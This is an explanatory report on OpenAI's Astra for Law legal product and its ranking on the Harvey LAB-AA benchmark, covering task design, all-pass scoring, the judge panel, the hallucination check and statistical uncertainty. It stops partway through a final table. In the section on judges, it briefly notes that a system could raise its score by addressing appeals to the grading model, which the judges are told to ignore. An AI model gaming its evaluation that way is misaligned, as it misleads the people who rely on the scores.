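# Astra for Law: OpenAI's first-place ranking across 24 areas of law, and how to judge and use the product

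## What OpenAI announced and what Astra for Law is

Astra for Law is a version of OpenAI's Astra model set up for legal research and drafting. It combines the model with a searchable collection of US legal sources, instructions for legal analysis and writing, administrative controls, and connections to software that law firms already use. OpenAI introduced it on 17 September 2026 and released an updated version on 17 November 2026.

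In *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026), OpenAI describes the updated system it released in November as "state-of-the-art on Harvey LAB-AA", a test of legal work across 24 practice areas. It also calls the system "a top performer" on LAB: USCL, which tests brief writing, and on the Legal Research Bench from the testing firm Vals AI. With the release, OpenAI let every customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, its edition for organisations, request access to the product.

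First place on Harvey LAB-AA means the best overall score, not first place in each of the 24 areas. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks systems by their average score over 120 tasks, five from each area. A system can therefore rank first even if a rival does better work in tax or bankruptcy. OpenAI's summary, that Astra for Law "ranked first in a launch evaluation spanning 24 areas of law", is accurate but could be mistaken for a claim of 24 separate wins.

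OpenAI used the word "first" only for Harvey LAB-AA. Its wording for the other two tests was weaker, since a "top performer" may have come second or fourth.

Artificial Analysis ran that test itself, so the ranking does not rest on OpenAI's own measurements. Harvey, the legal AI company that wrote the tasks, has closer ties to OpenAI. It worked with Artificial Analysis on the current version of the test, developed LAB: USCL with Grubel, and is among the customers that OpenAI says will build products on Astra for Law. Harvey also trains its own model, so its commercial interests partly conflict with OpenAI's. None of this is evidence that the test favours OpenAI, but a buyer should know about Harvey's role.

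### Benchmarks, agents, rubrics and hallucinations

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that lets people compare AI systems. Harvey published its Legal Agent Benchmark, or Harvey LAB, in May 2026. According to *Harvey LAB*, a page by Mercor, which worked with Harvey on the benchmark, practising lawyers broke real client matters into the sort of assignment a partner gives an associate, then wrote down what a partner or client would check in the finished work. The public set has 1,749 tasks. Artificial Analysis uses a private set of 120, which makes developers less likely to train their models on the test questions.

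The first place that OpenAI announced applies only to Harvey LAB-AA, the version of Harvey LAB run by Artificial Analysis. Mercor hosts a leaderboard for Harvey LAB, and Vals AI (2026) runs another variant. These versions are set up differently, so their scores cannot be compared with each other. Artificial Analysis also warns against comparing results from the current version of Harvey LAB-AA with those from the first.

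An agent is a model that works through a job in many steps. It opens files, uses tools, decides what to do next based on the results, and produces a finished document. One sample task on the Artificial Analysis site gives the system an internal memo and a folder of contracts from a company that is for sale. The system must find the provisions on change of control and assignment, which govern what happens to a contract when the company changes hands or when a party wants to transfer the contract to someone else. It must then write a report for the deal team and save it as a Word file.

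Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), the article that introduced the test in July, reports that the leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, took about 64 turns and 17 minutes for an average task. A turn is one round in which the model acts or writes.

A rubric is the marking scheme for a task. In Harvey LAB-AA, it is a list of pass-or-fail criteria. For the report on the contracts, a criterion might require the author to flag a particular supply agreement that the supplier could end after a takeover. A task earns credit in the headline score only if the work meets every criterion, which is why the winning score of 20.8% looks low compared with school marks.

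A hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact without support in its sources. The most notorious example among lawyers is the invented citation. Harvey LAB-AA checks more narrowly for statements that conflict with the documents in the task folder or have no support there. Artificial Analysis classes these errors as material or minor. A material hallucination would mislead a reader on a point of substance, and the system gets no credit for the task. A minor one is a real error that would probably not change the legal reading. The check therefore measures how faithfully a system handles a file. It doesn't test whether a cited case is still good law, so a lawyer has to look that up.

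### The parts of the product

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026), said that law firms could use the system directly in ChatGPT and that legal technology companies such as Harvey and Legora would be able to build it into their own products. A lawyer may therefore use Astra for Law inside another vendor's software, with that vendor's instructions and tools added.

The model does the reading, reasoning and writing. The legal search index lets it look up sources while it works instead of relying on what it retained from training. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) lists the index's contents as case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions, all from the US. A firm that advises on English or German law would get the model and the instructions, but no comparable collection of sources for its jurisdiction.

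The instructions are standing text that guides how the model analyzes legal questions and writes up the results. Users of any chatbot can write their own instructions, and many firms do. OpenAI has written a set for legal work and supplies it with the product.

The administrative controls cover confidentiality and access to information. At launch, OpenAI offered to keep none of the data that eligible firms send through its programming interface, and it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise use from human review by default. Riley reported that OpenAI and the law firm Latham & Watkins were still designing controls for information permissions, client instructions and ethical walls, which keep lawyers on one matter from seeing the files of a conflicting one. A firm that depends on such walls should ask what OpenAI has built since then.

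At launch, software partners supplied 26 plugins, which are add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other programs. These programs include Relativity, which firms use to sift documents in litigation; Clio, which they use to run a practice; and iManage, which stores documents. Lawyers and legal engineers outside that group of vendors contributed nine more plugins, with 47 custom skills in total. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. On the same day, Everlaw (2026), which sells a platform for litigation and investigations, announced a plugin for ChatGPT Enterprise. A plugin generally helps only a firm that already has the program it connects to, so the number that matters to a buyer is how many of the 26 work with its existing software.

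Thomson Reuters, which owns one of the large legal research businesses, took part in the launch. It was bringing material from its HighQ service into ChatGPT and previewing a connector to its own legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal. But its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told the press that "the value is not in connectivity alone" and that lawyers also need trusted content, context about the matter and governance. Thomson Reuters sells all of these, so the remark is partly a sales pitch. It is still fair, because a plugin that links to a document store does not make the documents in it complete or current.

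Some of the tools in the launch coverage are separate from Astra for Law. OpenAI's engineers had been working inside individual firms to build software on ChatGPT Enterprise. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, has an analyser that compares a new deal with the firm's negotiating playbooks and chosen precedents and proposes edits. Other firms do not get this analyser with Astra for Law.

### Configuration and legal training

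A developer can adapt a general model to a profession by training it further on material from the field, or by leaving the model unchanged and adjusting its instructions, the sources it can search and the tools it can call. OpenAI describes the second approach. In its launch post, it says the product combines GPT-6 Astra with "settings, tools, and context tailored for professional legal work", and in the November post it refers to "our latest model configuration". Riley said Astra for Law "is not a new model".

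*OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (Lewallen, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the product as "tuned for precise and thorough work". Given the rest of OpenAI's account, "tuned" seems to mean a choice of settings here, although in AI it often means further training.

The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, did receive training for office work in general. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes OpenAI as crediting the model, at its release, with "targeted training for professional environments". The article also reports that it scored 59.3% on an evaluation of 55 professional subdomains, some of them legal, against 53.6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Any legal skill that training produced is also available to customers who use the general model without Astra for Law.

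Harvey took the other route and trained its own model, Harvey Tenet. It started from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and worked with the company Fireworks to train it further on synthetic data, public legal data and material from human experts. Harvey reports that this training substantially improved the model's performance on Harvey LAB tasks held back from the training data. Harvey also improved the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task.

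If Astra for Law differs from ordinary Astra only in configuration, the two reason in the same way and share the same weaknesses, and the reason to buy the legal product is its index, instructions and connections. A firm could reproduce some of this with good instructions and a subscription to a legal database. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard gives a rough measure of what the package adds, because the general model GPT-6.2 Astra is in second place, at 15.0%.

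Configuration also makes it easy to change the underlying model. The September release used GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis lists the November version as Astra for Law 6.2, which matches GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released the same month. A firm that tested the product in October therefore tested an older model, and its findings may no longer hold.

The product appears under several names. In September, the version in ChatGPT's model menu was called "GPT-6 Astra Law", and OpenAI calls its wider offering to the legal profession "OpenAI for Law". The full label on the leaderboard is "Astra for Law 6.2 (Max)", where "Max" is the reasoning effort, a setting for how much work the model does before it answers. The model earned its first-place score at that setting, so a firm that chooses a lower one to save time or money may not get the same quality.

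### From selected firms to open requests

OpenAI moved from a legal sales team to a widely advertised product in about half a year:

- Around June 2026 OpenAI set up a unit for the legal industry under Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad. Practice Source's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* read the appointment as a sign that OpenAI meant to compete directly for the legal market.
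- On 7 July Artificial Analysis opened Harvey LAB-AA. No OpenAI model was among the five leaders that it named.
- By 7 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, the general model.
- On 17 September it launched Astra for Law for selected firms, which reached it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a scheme called Trusted Access.
- On 17 November it released the updated version and invited requests from all ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

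ChatGPT Enterprise, through which customers have had access to Astra for Law since November, is the edition of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. It differs from a personal subscription mainly in what the employer can control. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, an older post, describes tools for managing compliance, data security and user access, and names PwC and Moderna among the customers. Pricing normally seems to combine a monthly platform fee per user with a charge for usage, judging by OpenAI's offer of 4 December 2026 to public agencies in California. *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants* describes the offer, which waived the platform fee and halved the usage charge.

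Since the November change, any organisation on ChatGPT Enterprise may request Astra for Law, though a request does not guarantee access. Previously, OpenAI chose the firms. The invitation does not cover sole practitioners with personal ChatGPT subscriptions or companies that want to build on the system through a programming interface. At the September launch, OpenAI promised those companies their own version, but Riley reported that it gave no date or price.

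## How the 24-area test sets and scores its tasks

The 120 tasks behind the ranking are private, but Harvey has published others of the same design. Each task has an instruction, a folder of documents, one or more files the system must hand in, and a rubric. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) uses a merger to show how these parts fit together.

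### A merger task from instruction to rubric

A buyer proposes to acquire all the equity of Crestview Software Solutions, a fictional company, for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, so the deal team needs to know which contracts are at risk and how much money depends on them.

The system receives background on the deal, a short instruction from a partner and a data room, which is the set of documents a company opens to a prospective buyer. The data room holds eight material contracts and other papers that may or may not matter, such as the annual 10-K report and a deferred compensation plan. The partner wants the system to identify the clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

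Harvey's instructions average about fifty words. They state what the partner needs but not how to produce it, so the system has to work out which files are relevant. The agreements also define a change of control inconsistently, so the system has to find each clause and reconcile the definitions in the memo.

Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria to cover them. Each issue has four to nine criteria on the underlying facts, the severity of the problem, the money at stake and the action to recommend. An easy criterion is whether the memo includes the fact that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones require the total financial exposure across the agreements, or a single timeline of all the necessary consents and waivers.

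A judge model, an AI model that grades another system's work, then reads the memo and marks each of the 57 criteria as pass or fail. A memo that met 56 of them but left out the dollar exposure under one contract would satisfy 98% of the rubric and still fail the task.

### Why near misses earn nothing

Grupen and colleagues justify this rule by pointing to how lawyers use such work. They consider a deal report that finds eight of ten risks "materially incomplete", not 80% useful. A missed risk could change the economics of the deal, force the team to redo its analysis before closing, or be discovered only after the money has been paid.

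That is a good argument about missed risks, but it is weaker for some of the other requirements, because Harvey's criteria also cover formatting choices. A partner can fix a formatting slip in a minute, yet it counts as much in the score as an overlooked right to terminate. The all-pass rate therefore probably understates how many documents a lawyer could use after light editing.

The rule also makes scores fall steeply as rubrics get longer. If a system had an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion, its chance of meeting all 57 would be about 5% (0.95^57). To pass half of those tasks, it would need to meet each criterion about 98.8% of the time.

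Real systems do better than this calculation suggests because their misses tend to cluster in the same tasks. When Artificial Analysis opened the first version of the test in July, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the criteria and fully passed 14.2% of the tasks. If its misses had been independent and each task had 57 criteria, it would have passed only about 2%. Of the 28 models in that round, 13 did not fully pass any task.

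The firm also publishes near-pass rates, which allow one or two missed criteria, for readers who find the rule too harsh. It sets the allowance as a number of misses rather than a percentage because its rubrics range from 44 to 90 criteria, with a median of 55. A 2% allowance, for example, would allow one miss on a 90-criterion rubric but none on a 44-criterion one.

### Harvey LAB's tasks and practice areas

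The first release of Harvey LAB had about 1,250 tasks and 75,000 criteria, an average of 60 per task. On 12 June, Harvey added 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts, aimed at in-house legal teams (Pinkston, 2026, *Harvey Expands Legal Agent Benchmark to Contract Negotiation*). This probably explains why the public set grew to 1,749 tasks.

The original tasks cover 24 practice areas. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a leaderboard built on the same benchmark, and the launch article by Artificial Analysis between them name twelve:

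- corporate mergers and acquisitions
- capital markets
- corporate governance
- real estate
- intellectual property
- data privacy and cybersecurity
- energy and natural resources
- tax
- bankruptcy
- litigation
- arbitration and international dispute resolution
- trusts, estates and private clients

Harvey chose the 24 areas as a representative sample of what associates at large law firms regularly do. It says the list is not exhaustive, since a large firm can have hundreds of practices, and that the test also omits many types of task within the 24 areas. A buyer should therefore check how closely the public tasks resemble its own work, even if its practice area is on the list.

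Harvey's lawyers started from real client matters, but at least some of the documents in the tasks are artificial. Grupen and colleagues credit Julio Pereyra with a pipeline for generating documents and scenarios that let Harvey create many tasks. The issues are planted, so the people who write the rubric know what there is to find and the work can be marked. A real data room may also contain problems that nobody has noticed. If a system found an unplanned problem in a Harvey task, it would get no credit.

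The rubrics also reflect Harvey's own view of good legal work. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of 'LAB,' an Open-Source, Long-Horizon Benchmark* (2026) points out that the company that made these choices sells products in this market. Harvey did consult widely, and it thanks OpenAI and three of OpenAI's competitors, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral, for contributing to the benchmark and the research around it.

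### How Artificial Analysis runs the tasks

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each system attempts each of the 120 private tasks once. It works in the firm's open-source harness, Stirrup, inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) with no internet connection. The sandbox contains the task's documents and ordinary software for reading and writing Word, Excel and PDF files. The system has up to 200 turns and must formally submit its files at the end, because the judges see only those files.

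Under the prompt's instructions, the system cannot consult the user. If something is unclear, it should make a reasonable assumption and record it in a short summary when it submits. An associate could ask the partner instead. Harvey LAB-AA therefore does not test whether a system knows when to ask, which is part of an associate's job.

Artificial Analysis wrote its own prompts and changed several of Harvey's working rules. The table compares the two versions, using Vals AI's list of Harvey's tools.

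| Feature | Harvey's set-up | Harvey LAB-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Six, for running commands and for reading, writing, editing and searching files | Code execution, plus an image viewer for models that can process images |
| Ready-made skills | Scripts for creating Word, Excel and PowerPoint files | None |
| File names | Best-effort matching | Exact matching |
| Redlines (drafts that show proposed changes) | Helper script for producing them | Genuine Word tracked changes, with no helper script |
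| Tasks that outgrow the model's memory | No condensing of earlier steps | The harness condenses earlier steps so that the model can continue |
| What the judge sees of the assignment | Title only | Full instructions |
| Temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's output) | 0 | Usually 0.6 for reasoning models, 0 for others |

The smaller set of tools probably makes little difference. Vals AI, which runs Harvey's own harness with some modifications, found that 93% of tool calls went to two of the six tools, one for running commands and one for reading files, and a system can do both by executing code. The lack of skills may matter more, because without them a model has to produce a well-formed redline or spreadsheet with general-purpose software, and mistakes there can make it fail criteria that have little to do with law.

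A system can score zero on a task for saving its work under the wrong file name. One public sample task asks for a file called "coc-analysis-report.docx", and a perfect report saved as "change-of-control-report.docx" would count as no report at all. A system also scores zero if it gives up, runs out of turns or submits an empty or unreadable file. If it submits only some of the files a criterion depends on, the judges still mark that criterion using the files they have.

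Artificial Analysis includes a label on its charts for an "integrated legal search index", but in its account of the offline sandbox it does not explain whether Astra for Law could search its index during the test. Harvey designed the tasks so that the folder holds the materials needed for the work, which should make an index matter less here than in legal research. It could still help with a criterion that depends on a point of law.

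### What version 1.1 changed

Artificial Analysis replaced the July version of the test with version 1.1 in September or early October 2026. The change came no earlier than September because Grok 4.7, one of the new judge models, was released that month. The Chinese technology site DoNews reported on 10 October that Grok 4.7 had taken first place on version 1.1 (*Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一*), so the new version was in use at least five weeks before OpenAI released the updated Astra for Law.

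For the update, Harvey supplied a corrected set of private tasks. Vals AI, which also uses Harvey's private tasks, reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria that no system could satisfy and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Under all-pass marking, one impossible criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. If the 17 criteria belonged to 17 different tasks, a flawless system could have passed at most 103 of the 120, or 86%. Harvey LAB-AA probably received the same corrections, which would be one reason why scores from its two versions are not comparable.

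Version 1.1 also has a new headline score, the hallucination-gated all-pass rate. The firm's accounts of the previous headline score differ. In July it presented the all-pass rate as the primary measure, but according to the methodology, version 1.1 replaced the criterion pass rate. The firm may have changed the headline score between July and version 1.1.

#### The hallucination check

A rubric mostly rewards a system for what it includes and does little to discourage false additions. A long memo that covered all 57 points in the merger task would pass even if it also contained an invented deadline, as long as no criterion concerned that deadline.

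Artificial Analysis reports that in Harvey's preference studies, hallucinations were a main factor when experts chose between two otherwise comprehensive answers. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (de la Roche, 2025) describes how Harvey makes comparisons of this kind, in which lawyers look at two outputs for the same task and say which they prefer, or that they have no preference.

The check for material hallucinations can move a system far down the ranking. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, more than Astra for Law, but it averages 1.68 material hallucinations per task and ranks tenth.

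The check has two stages. First, a judge model called the lister flags statements in the submitted document that appear to be false, with quotations as evidence. Then another judge, the skeptic, examines each flag against the same source documents. It upholds the flag, dismisses it or merges it with another, and it reconsiders how serious the error is. A task scores zero only if at least one material flag remains.

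The lister looks for contradictions, unsupported claims, and content attributed to a document that does not contain it. In the merger task, a memo would contradict its sources if it said the Pinnacle licence ends on a change of control, because the licence continues without exclusivity. Errors about the law itself do not count.

The skeptic can remove flags but cannot add any, so the system is not penalized for a false statement that the lister overlooks. Artificial Analysis also keeps the check's scope fairly conservative. For both reasons, the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high. This protects systems from unfair zeros, but a low count does not prove that a document is free of errors.

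#### Three judges in place of one

In the July version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Version 1.1 uses a panel of three: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each judge marks every criterion in the rubric, with reasoning effort set to medium.

The judges receive criteria in batches, with instructions to decide each on its own merits and to ignore any passage in the submitted work that is addressed to the judge or requests a different verdict. Without the second instruction, a system might raise its score by appealing to the judge directly.

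Artificial Analysis says Harvey uses one judge, while Vals AI says Harvey's protocol has two. Harvey may have changed its practice. In its own runs, Vals AI uses GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges and averages their results.

### The score as a formula

In version 1.1, the score for a task depends on how many judges pass the whole rubric and on whether the document contains a material hallucination:

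**Task score = H × (number of judges who pass every criterion ÷ 3)**

H is 0 if the hallucination check upholds at least one material flag, and 1 otherwise. The headline score is the mean over all the tasks:

**Headline score = sum of the 120 task scores ÷ 120**

The table applies the formula to a memo with 57 criteria, like the one in the merger task. It also gives the criterion pass rate, which Artificial Analysis calculates before accounting for hallucinations.

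| Result for the memo | Criterion pass rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges pass every criterion | 100% | 1 |
| Two judges pass every criterion and the other fails one | 99.4% | 0.67 |
| Each judge fails one criterion | 98.2% | 0 |
| All three judges pass every criterion, but the memo contains a material hallucination | 100% | 0 |

A memo can score zero even if each criterion, taken separately, satisfies a majority of the judges. The formula counts only judges who are satisfied with the whole document, so if every judge objects to something different, none are counted.

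Suppose all three judges fully pass 15 of a system's tasks, two judges fully pass another 10, and only one judge fully passes a further 10. None of these documents contains a material hallucination. The system earns 15 points for the first group, 6.67 for the second and 3.33 for the third, or 25 in all. Dividing by 120 gives a headline score of 20.8%, which is also Astra for Law's score, although many other combinations would give the same result. One material hallucination in a task that all three judges passed would reduce the total to 24 and the headline score to 20.0%.

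Each headline score is based on 360 verdicts on whole tasks, three for each of the 120 tasks, so one verdict changes that score by 0.28 percentage points. Each practice area has only 15 verdicts, so the area scores are much coarser, with one verdict changing them by 6.7 points.

The headline score weights every task equally, but the criterion pass rate gives more weight to tasks with more criteria. Artificial Analysis pools the criteria from all the tasks, so a task with 90 criteria counts about twice as much as one with 44.

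### Reliability of the judge models

Artificial Analysis says it has tested its judges but has published few details. In July it described Gemini 3.1 Pro as "well-calibrated against a frontier panel", which presumably means that Gemini's marks were close to those of several other leading models. This does not show that lawyers would give similar marks. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis checked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour models from its own developer, and found "minimal bias". The methodology includes no figures for the bias or for how often the three judges agree.

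The leaderboard scores imply that the three judges do not always agree. If they were unanimous on every task, each system's score would be a whole number of tasks divided by 120. Of the 15 highest scores that Artificial Analysis lists, 11 cannot be written that way. For example, a score of 13.1% corresponds to 47 of the 360 verdicts, and 47 is not divisible by three. For each of those 11 entries, the judges must have disagreed on at least one task, but the scores are not enough to work out how many.

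Small errors by a judge have a large effect under all-pass marking. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria when marking a flawless document against a 55-criterion rubric. If the errors are independent, the judge will pass the document only about 58% of the time, or 33% with a 2% error rate. Averaging three judges' scores makes the result steadier but doesn't remove this bias toward low scores, because each judge still has to get the whole rubric right. A majority vote on each criterion would remove most of it. Judges can also wrongly pass a document that missed a point, so nobody can tell from the published scores whether they are too low or too high.

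The three-model panel limits how much OpenAI could gain if GPT-6 Sol preferred OpenAI's models when marking the rubric. If GPT-6 Sol wrongly passed a document that Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 both failed, the task would score 0.33 instead of zero. A general preference for OpenAI's models would also help GPT-6.2 Astra, which came second, so it would not readily explain why Astra for Law ranked higher.

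The hallucination check has no comparable safeguard. Artificial Analysis chose GPT-6 Sol for it, at high reasoning effort, and names no other model for either stage. An OpenAI model therefore helps determine which tasks score zero, and OpenAI's own models currently have far fewer material flags than their closest rivals. They may make fewer such errors, or GPT-6 Sol may be worse at detecting the mistakes of models that resemble it. Artificial Analysis says it compared several checkers before choosing GPT-6 Sol and found it effective on the models examined. Lawyers could best test the two explanations by checking a sample of documents from different developers, including documents with no flags, without knowing which system wrote them.

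## What first place in the test shows

On 3 December 2026, sixteen days after OpenAI announced its result, Astra for Law 6.2 still ranked first on version 1.1 of Harvey LAB-AA. Artificial Analysis listed it at 20.8%, ahead of OpenAI's general model GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.0%. None of the top 15 entries was released in December.

Those 15 entries cover 11 models, because some appear at more than one reasoning effort. The table shows each model at its best setting. "Score" is the hallucination-gated all-pass rate.

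| Rank | System | Developer | Score | Criterion pass rate | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | OpenAI | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder Full (Max) | Meta | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| 6 | GPT-6.2 Sol (Max) | OpenAI | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 |
| 7 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
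| 8 | Grok 4.7 (Xhigh) | SpaceXAI | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| 9 | Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | Meta | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| 11 | GPT-6 Astra (Max) | OpenAI | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| 13 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |
| 14 | GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | OpenAI | 6.9% | 90.6% | 0.09 |

In the July version of the test, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2%, almost double the 7.5% of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which tied for second. Scores from that version are not comparable with current ones, so the rise in the top score from 14.2% to 20.8% does not measure four months of progress. For the same reason, the current score of 7.2% for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 does not mean that it is half as good as Claude Fable 5, the model it replaced.

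Scores within version 1.1 can be compared, and the top score has risen fast. Grok 4.7 ranked first on 10 October, and its score in the December table is 9.4%. Astra for Law more than doubled that in under six weeks.

### How much the legal package adds

At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the September release, scores 8.6%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 15.0%. Astra for Law scores 20.8%. On these figures, the change of model added 6.4 points and the legal package added another 5.8.

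The score also depends on the effort setting. The general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 8.1% at medium effort, 13.3% at high, 12.8% at extra high and 15.0% at maximum. Dropping from maximum to medium lowers its score by 6.9 points, more than the legal package appears to add. Astra for Law appears among the top 15 only at maximum effort. A firm that runs Astra for Law at medium could get worse work than it would from the general model at maximum.

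### Why 94.4% of the criteria gives only 20.8% of the tasks

If misses were independent, a system that met 94.4% of the criteria would fully pass about 4% of tasks with 57 criteria (0.944^57 = 0.037). Astra for Law fully passes five times that share, so its misses, like those of July's leader, must be concentrated in some of the tasks.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the system meets each criterion 99.5% of the time on the quarter of tasks that suit it best, and 92.7% of the time on the rest. The average is still 94.4%. With 55 criteria per task, the system would fully pass about 76% of the first group and 1.5% of the second, or 20% overall. Nearly all the full passes would come from the first group. Real tasks surely don't divide so neatly into two groups, but a score of 20.8% probably reflects a similar mixture of some tasks that the system does almost perfectly and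 many that it is unlikely to pass fully.

On a typical rubric of 55 criteria, a 94.4% criterion pass rate means an average of three misses per document. If about a fifth of the documents have none, the unsuccessful documents average about four. Some will lack a single point and others a dozen. A lawyer who receives an unsuccessful document has most of the necessary analysis but has to find the omissions, which may mean going back through the folder.

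All-pass marking also magnifies small differences between systems. Astra for Law meets only 0.6 percentage points more of the criteria than GPT-6.2 Astra, or roughly 40 of about 6,600 criteria if rubrics average 55 each. Yet their headline scores, 20.8% and 15.0%, differ by the equivalent of seven whole tasks. The formula for independent criteria predicts a similar effect, because raising the pass rate from 93.8% to 94.4% makes a perfect document 1.4 times as likely, which matches the ratio of the headline scores. A reader may therefore find the two systems' work much more alike than their scores are.

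### The effect of the hallucination rule

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets more of the criteria than any other system in the table. Its documents miss about 2.2 points on a 55-criterion rubric, compared with 3.1 for Astra for Law. But they contain an average of 1.68 material hallucinations each, or about 200 over the 120 tasks, compared with three or four in total for Astra for Law.

A single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, so a model's result depends partly on how these errors are spread. Two hundred errors could affect every document or only half of them. If errors fall at random with an average of *m* per document, the share of documents with none is e^(−*m*). For Muse Spark, that share would be 19%, which would have capped its score below Astra for Law's actual result even if it had met every criterion in every task.

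The same formula gives a rough estimate of how the systems would have scored without the rule. The last column shows each score divided by the estimated share of clean documents. This further assumes that a document's errors are unrelated to whether it satisfies the rubric.

| System | Actual score | Documents with no material hallucination, if errors fall at random | Estimated score without the rule |
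|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 97% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 94% | 16% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 54% | 24% |
| Muse Wonder | 10.0% | 41% | 24% |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 48% | 20% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 19% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 47% | 15% |

On this estimate, all three Meta models would have finished ahead of Astra for Law without the hallucination rule. Their estimated figures are probably too high, because real errors tend to cluster in fewer documents, so the rule lowered these models' scores less than the estimate assumes. Modest clustering would put Muse Wonder Full and Muse Wonder back behind Astra for Law. Muse Spark would fall behind only if about 41% of its documents were clean, more than twice the share expected if errors were spread randomly. Astra for Law therefore probably ranks first because of the rule. Artificial Analysis could confirm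 this by adding an all-pass rate without the rule to its leaderboard.

The lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is different, because removing the hallucination rule would not have put the general model ahead. It had about seven material hallucinations in the whole test. Even if each had been the only flaw in a document, the model would have gained seven tasks without the rule, for a total of 25, the same as Astra for Law.

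Whether the rule suits a buyer depends on how its lawyers check drafts. A lawyer who compares each statement in a draft with the file will catch false statements about a contract, but not omissions, because they aren't on the page. A team that already checks every line might therefore prefer the broader coverage of Muse Spark. But a team that relies on the draft to tell it what the contracts say has good reason to want a system that makes one material error in 30 or 40 documents rather than five in every three.

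### How certain the lead is

Astra for Law's score of 20.8% represents 75 favorable verdicts out of 360 from the judges, equivalent to full credit on 25 of the 120 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra received 54, equivalent to 18 tasks. The seven-task lead could partly be luck, since another 120 similar tasks would have suited each system differently.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*):

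**√(0.208 × 0.792 ÷ 120) = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points**

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 13.5% to 28%. It is slightly wider than it needs to be, because the formula treats every task as scored 0 or 1, and partial scores of one-third and two-thirds reduce the variation. The same calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra gives about 8.6% to 21.4%, so the two intervals overlap considerably.

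To test the difference itself, one divides the gap by its own standard error:

**z = (0.208 − 0.150) ÷ √(0.037² + 0.033²) ≈ 1.2**

Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant when z is at least 1.96. If the two systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 24% of the time. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the general model to 15.5 points in favour of Astra for Law.

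Astra for Law is still probably the better of the two systems, with a probability of about 88% for someone who had no view beforehand. There is also some reason to expect this, because the product is the same model with legal instructions and sources added. But the test doesn't reliably measure how large the benefit is. A buyer who pays extra for the measured gain of 5.8 points could easily get no gain, or a gain of ten points.

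The evidence for a lead over lower-ranked systems is stronger. The same calculation gives a z of 1.6 against Muse Wonder Full, 2.1 against GPT-6.2 Sol, 2.5 against Grok 4.7 and 3.1 against Claude Fable 5.2. These values slightly overstate the winner's lead, because the top scorer among many systems has usually had some luck as well as ability. Its score would be more likely to fall than rise on a new set of tasks.

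#### What results for each task would add

Both systems attempted the same 120 tasks, but the calculation above treats their results as if they came from separate tests. Comparing the results task by task would remove much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. This comparison would depend only on tasks that one system passed and the other failed, since the rest don't help determine which system is better.

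Suppose, for simplicity, that Astra for Law fully passed 25 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra fully passed 18. The strength of the evidence for a real difference then depends on how many tasks both fully passed.

| Passed by both | Passed only by Astra for Law | Passed only by GPT-6.2 Astra | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the systems are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 17 | 8 | 1 | 3.9% |
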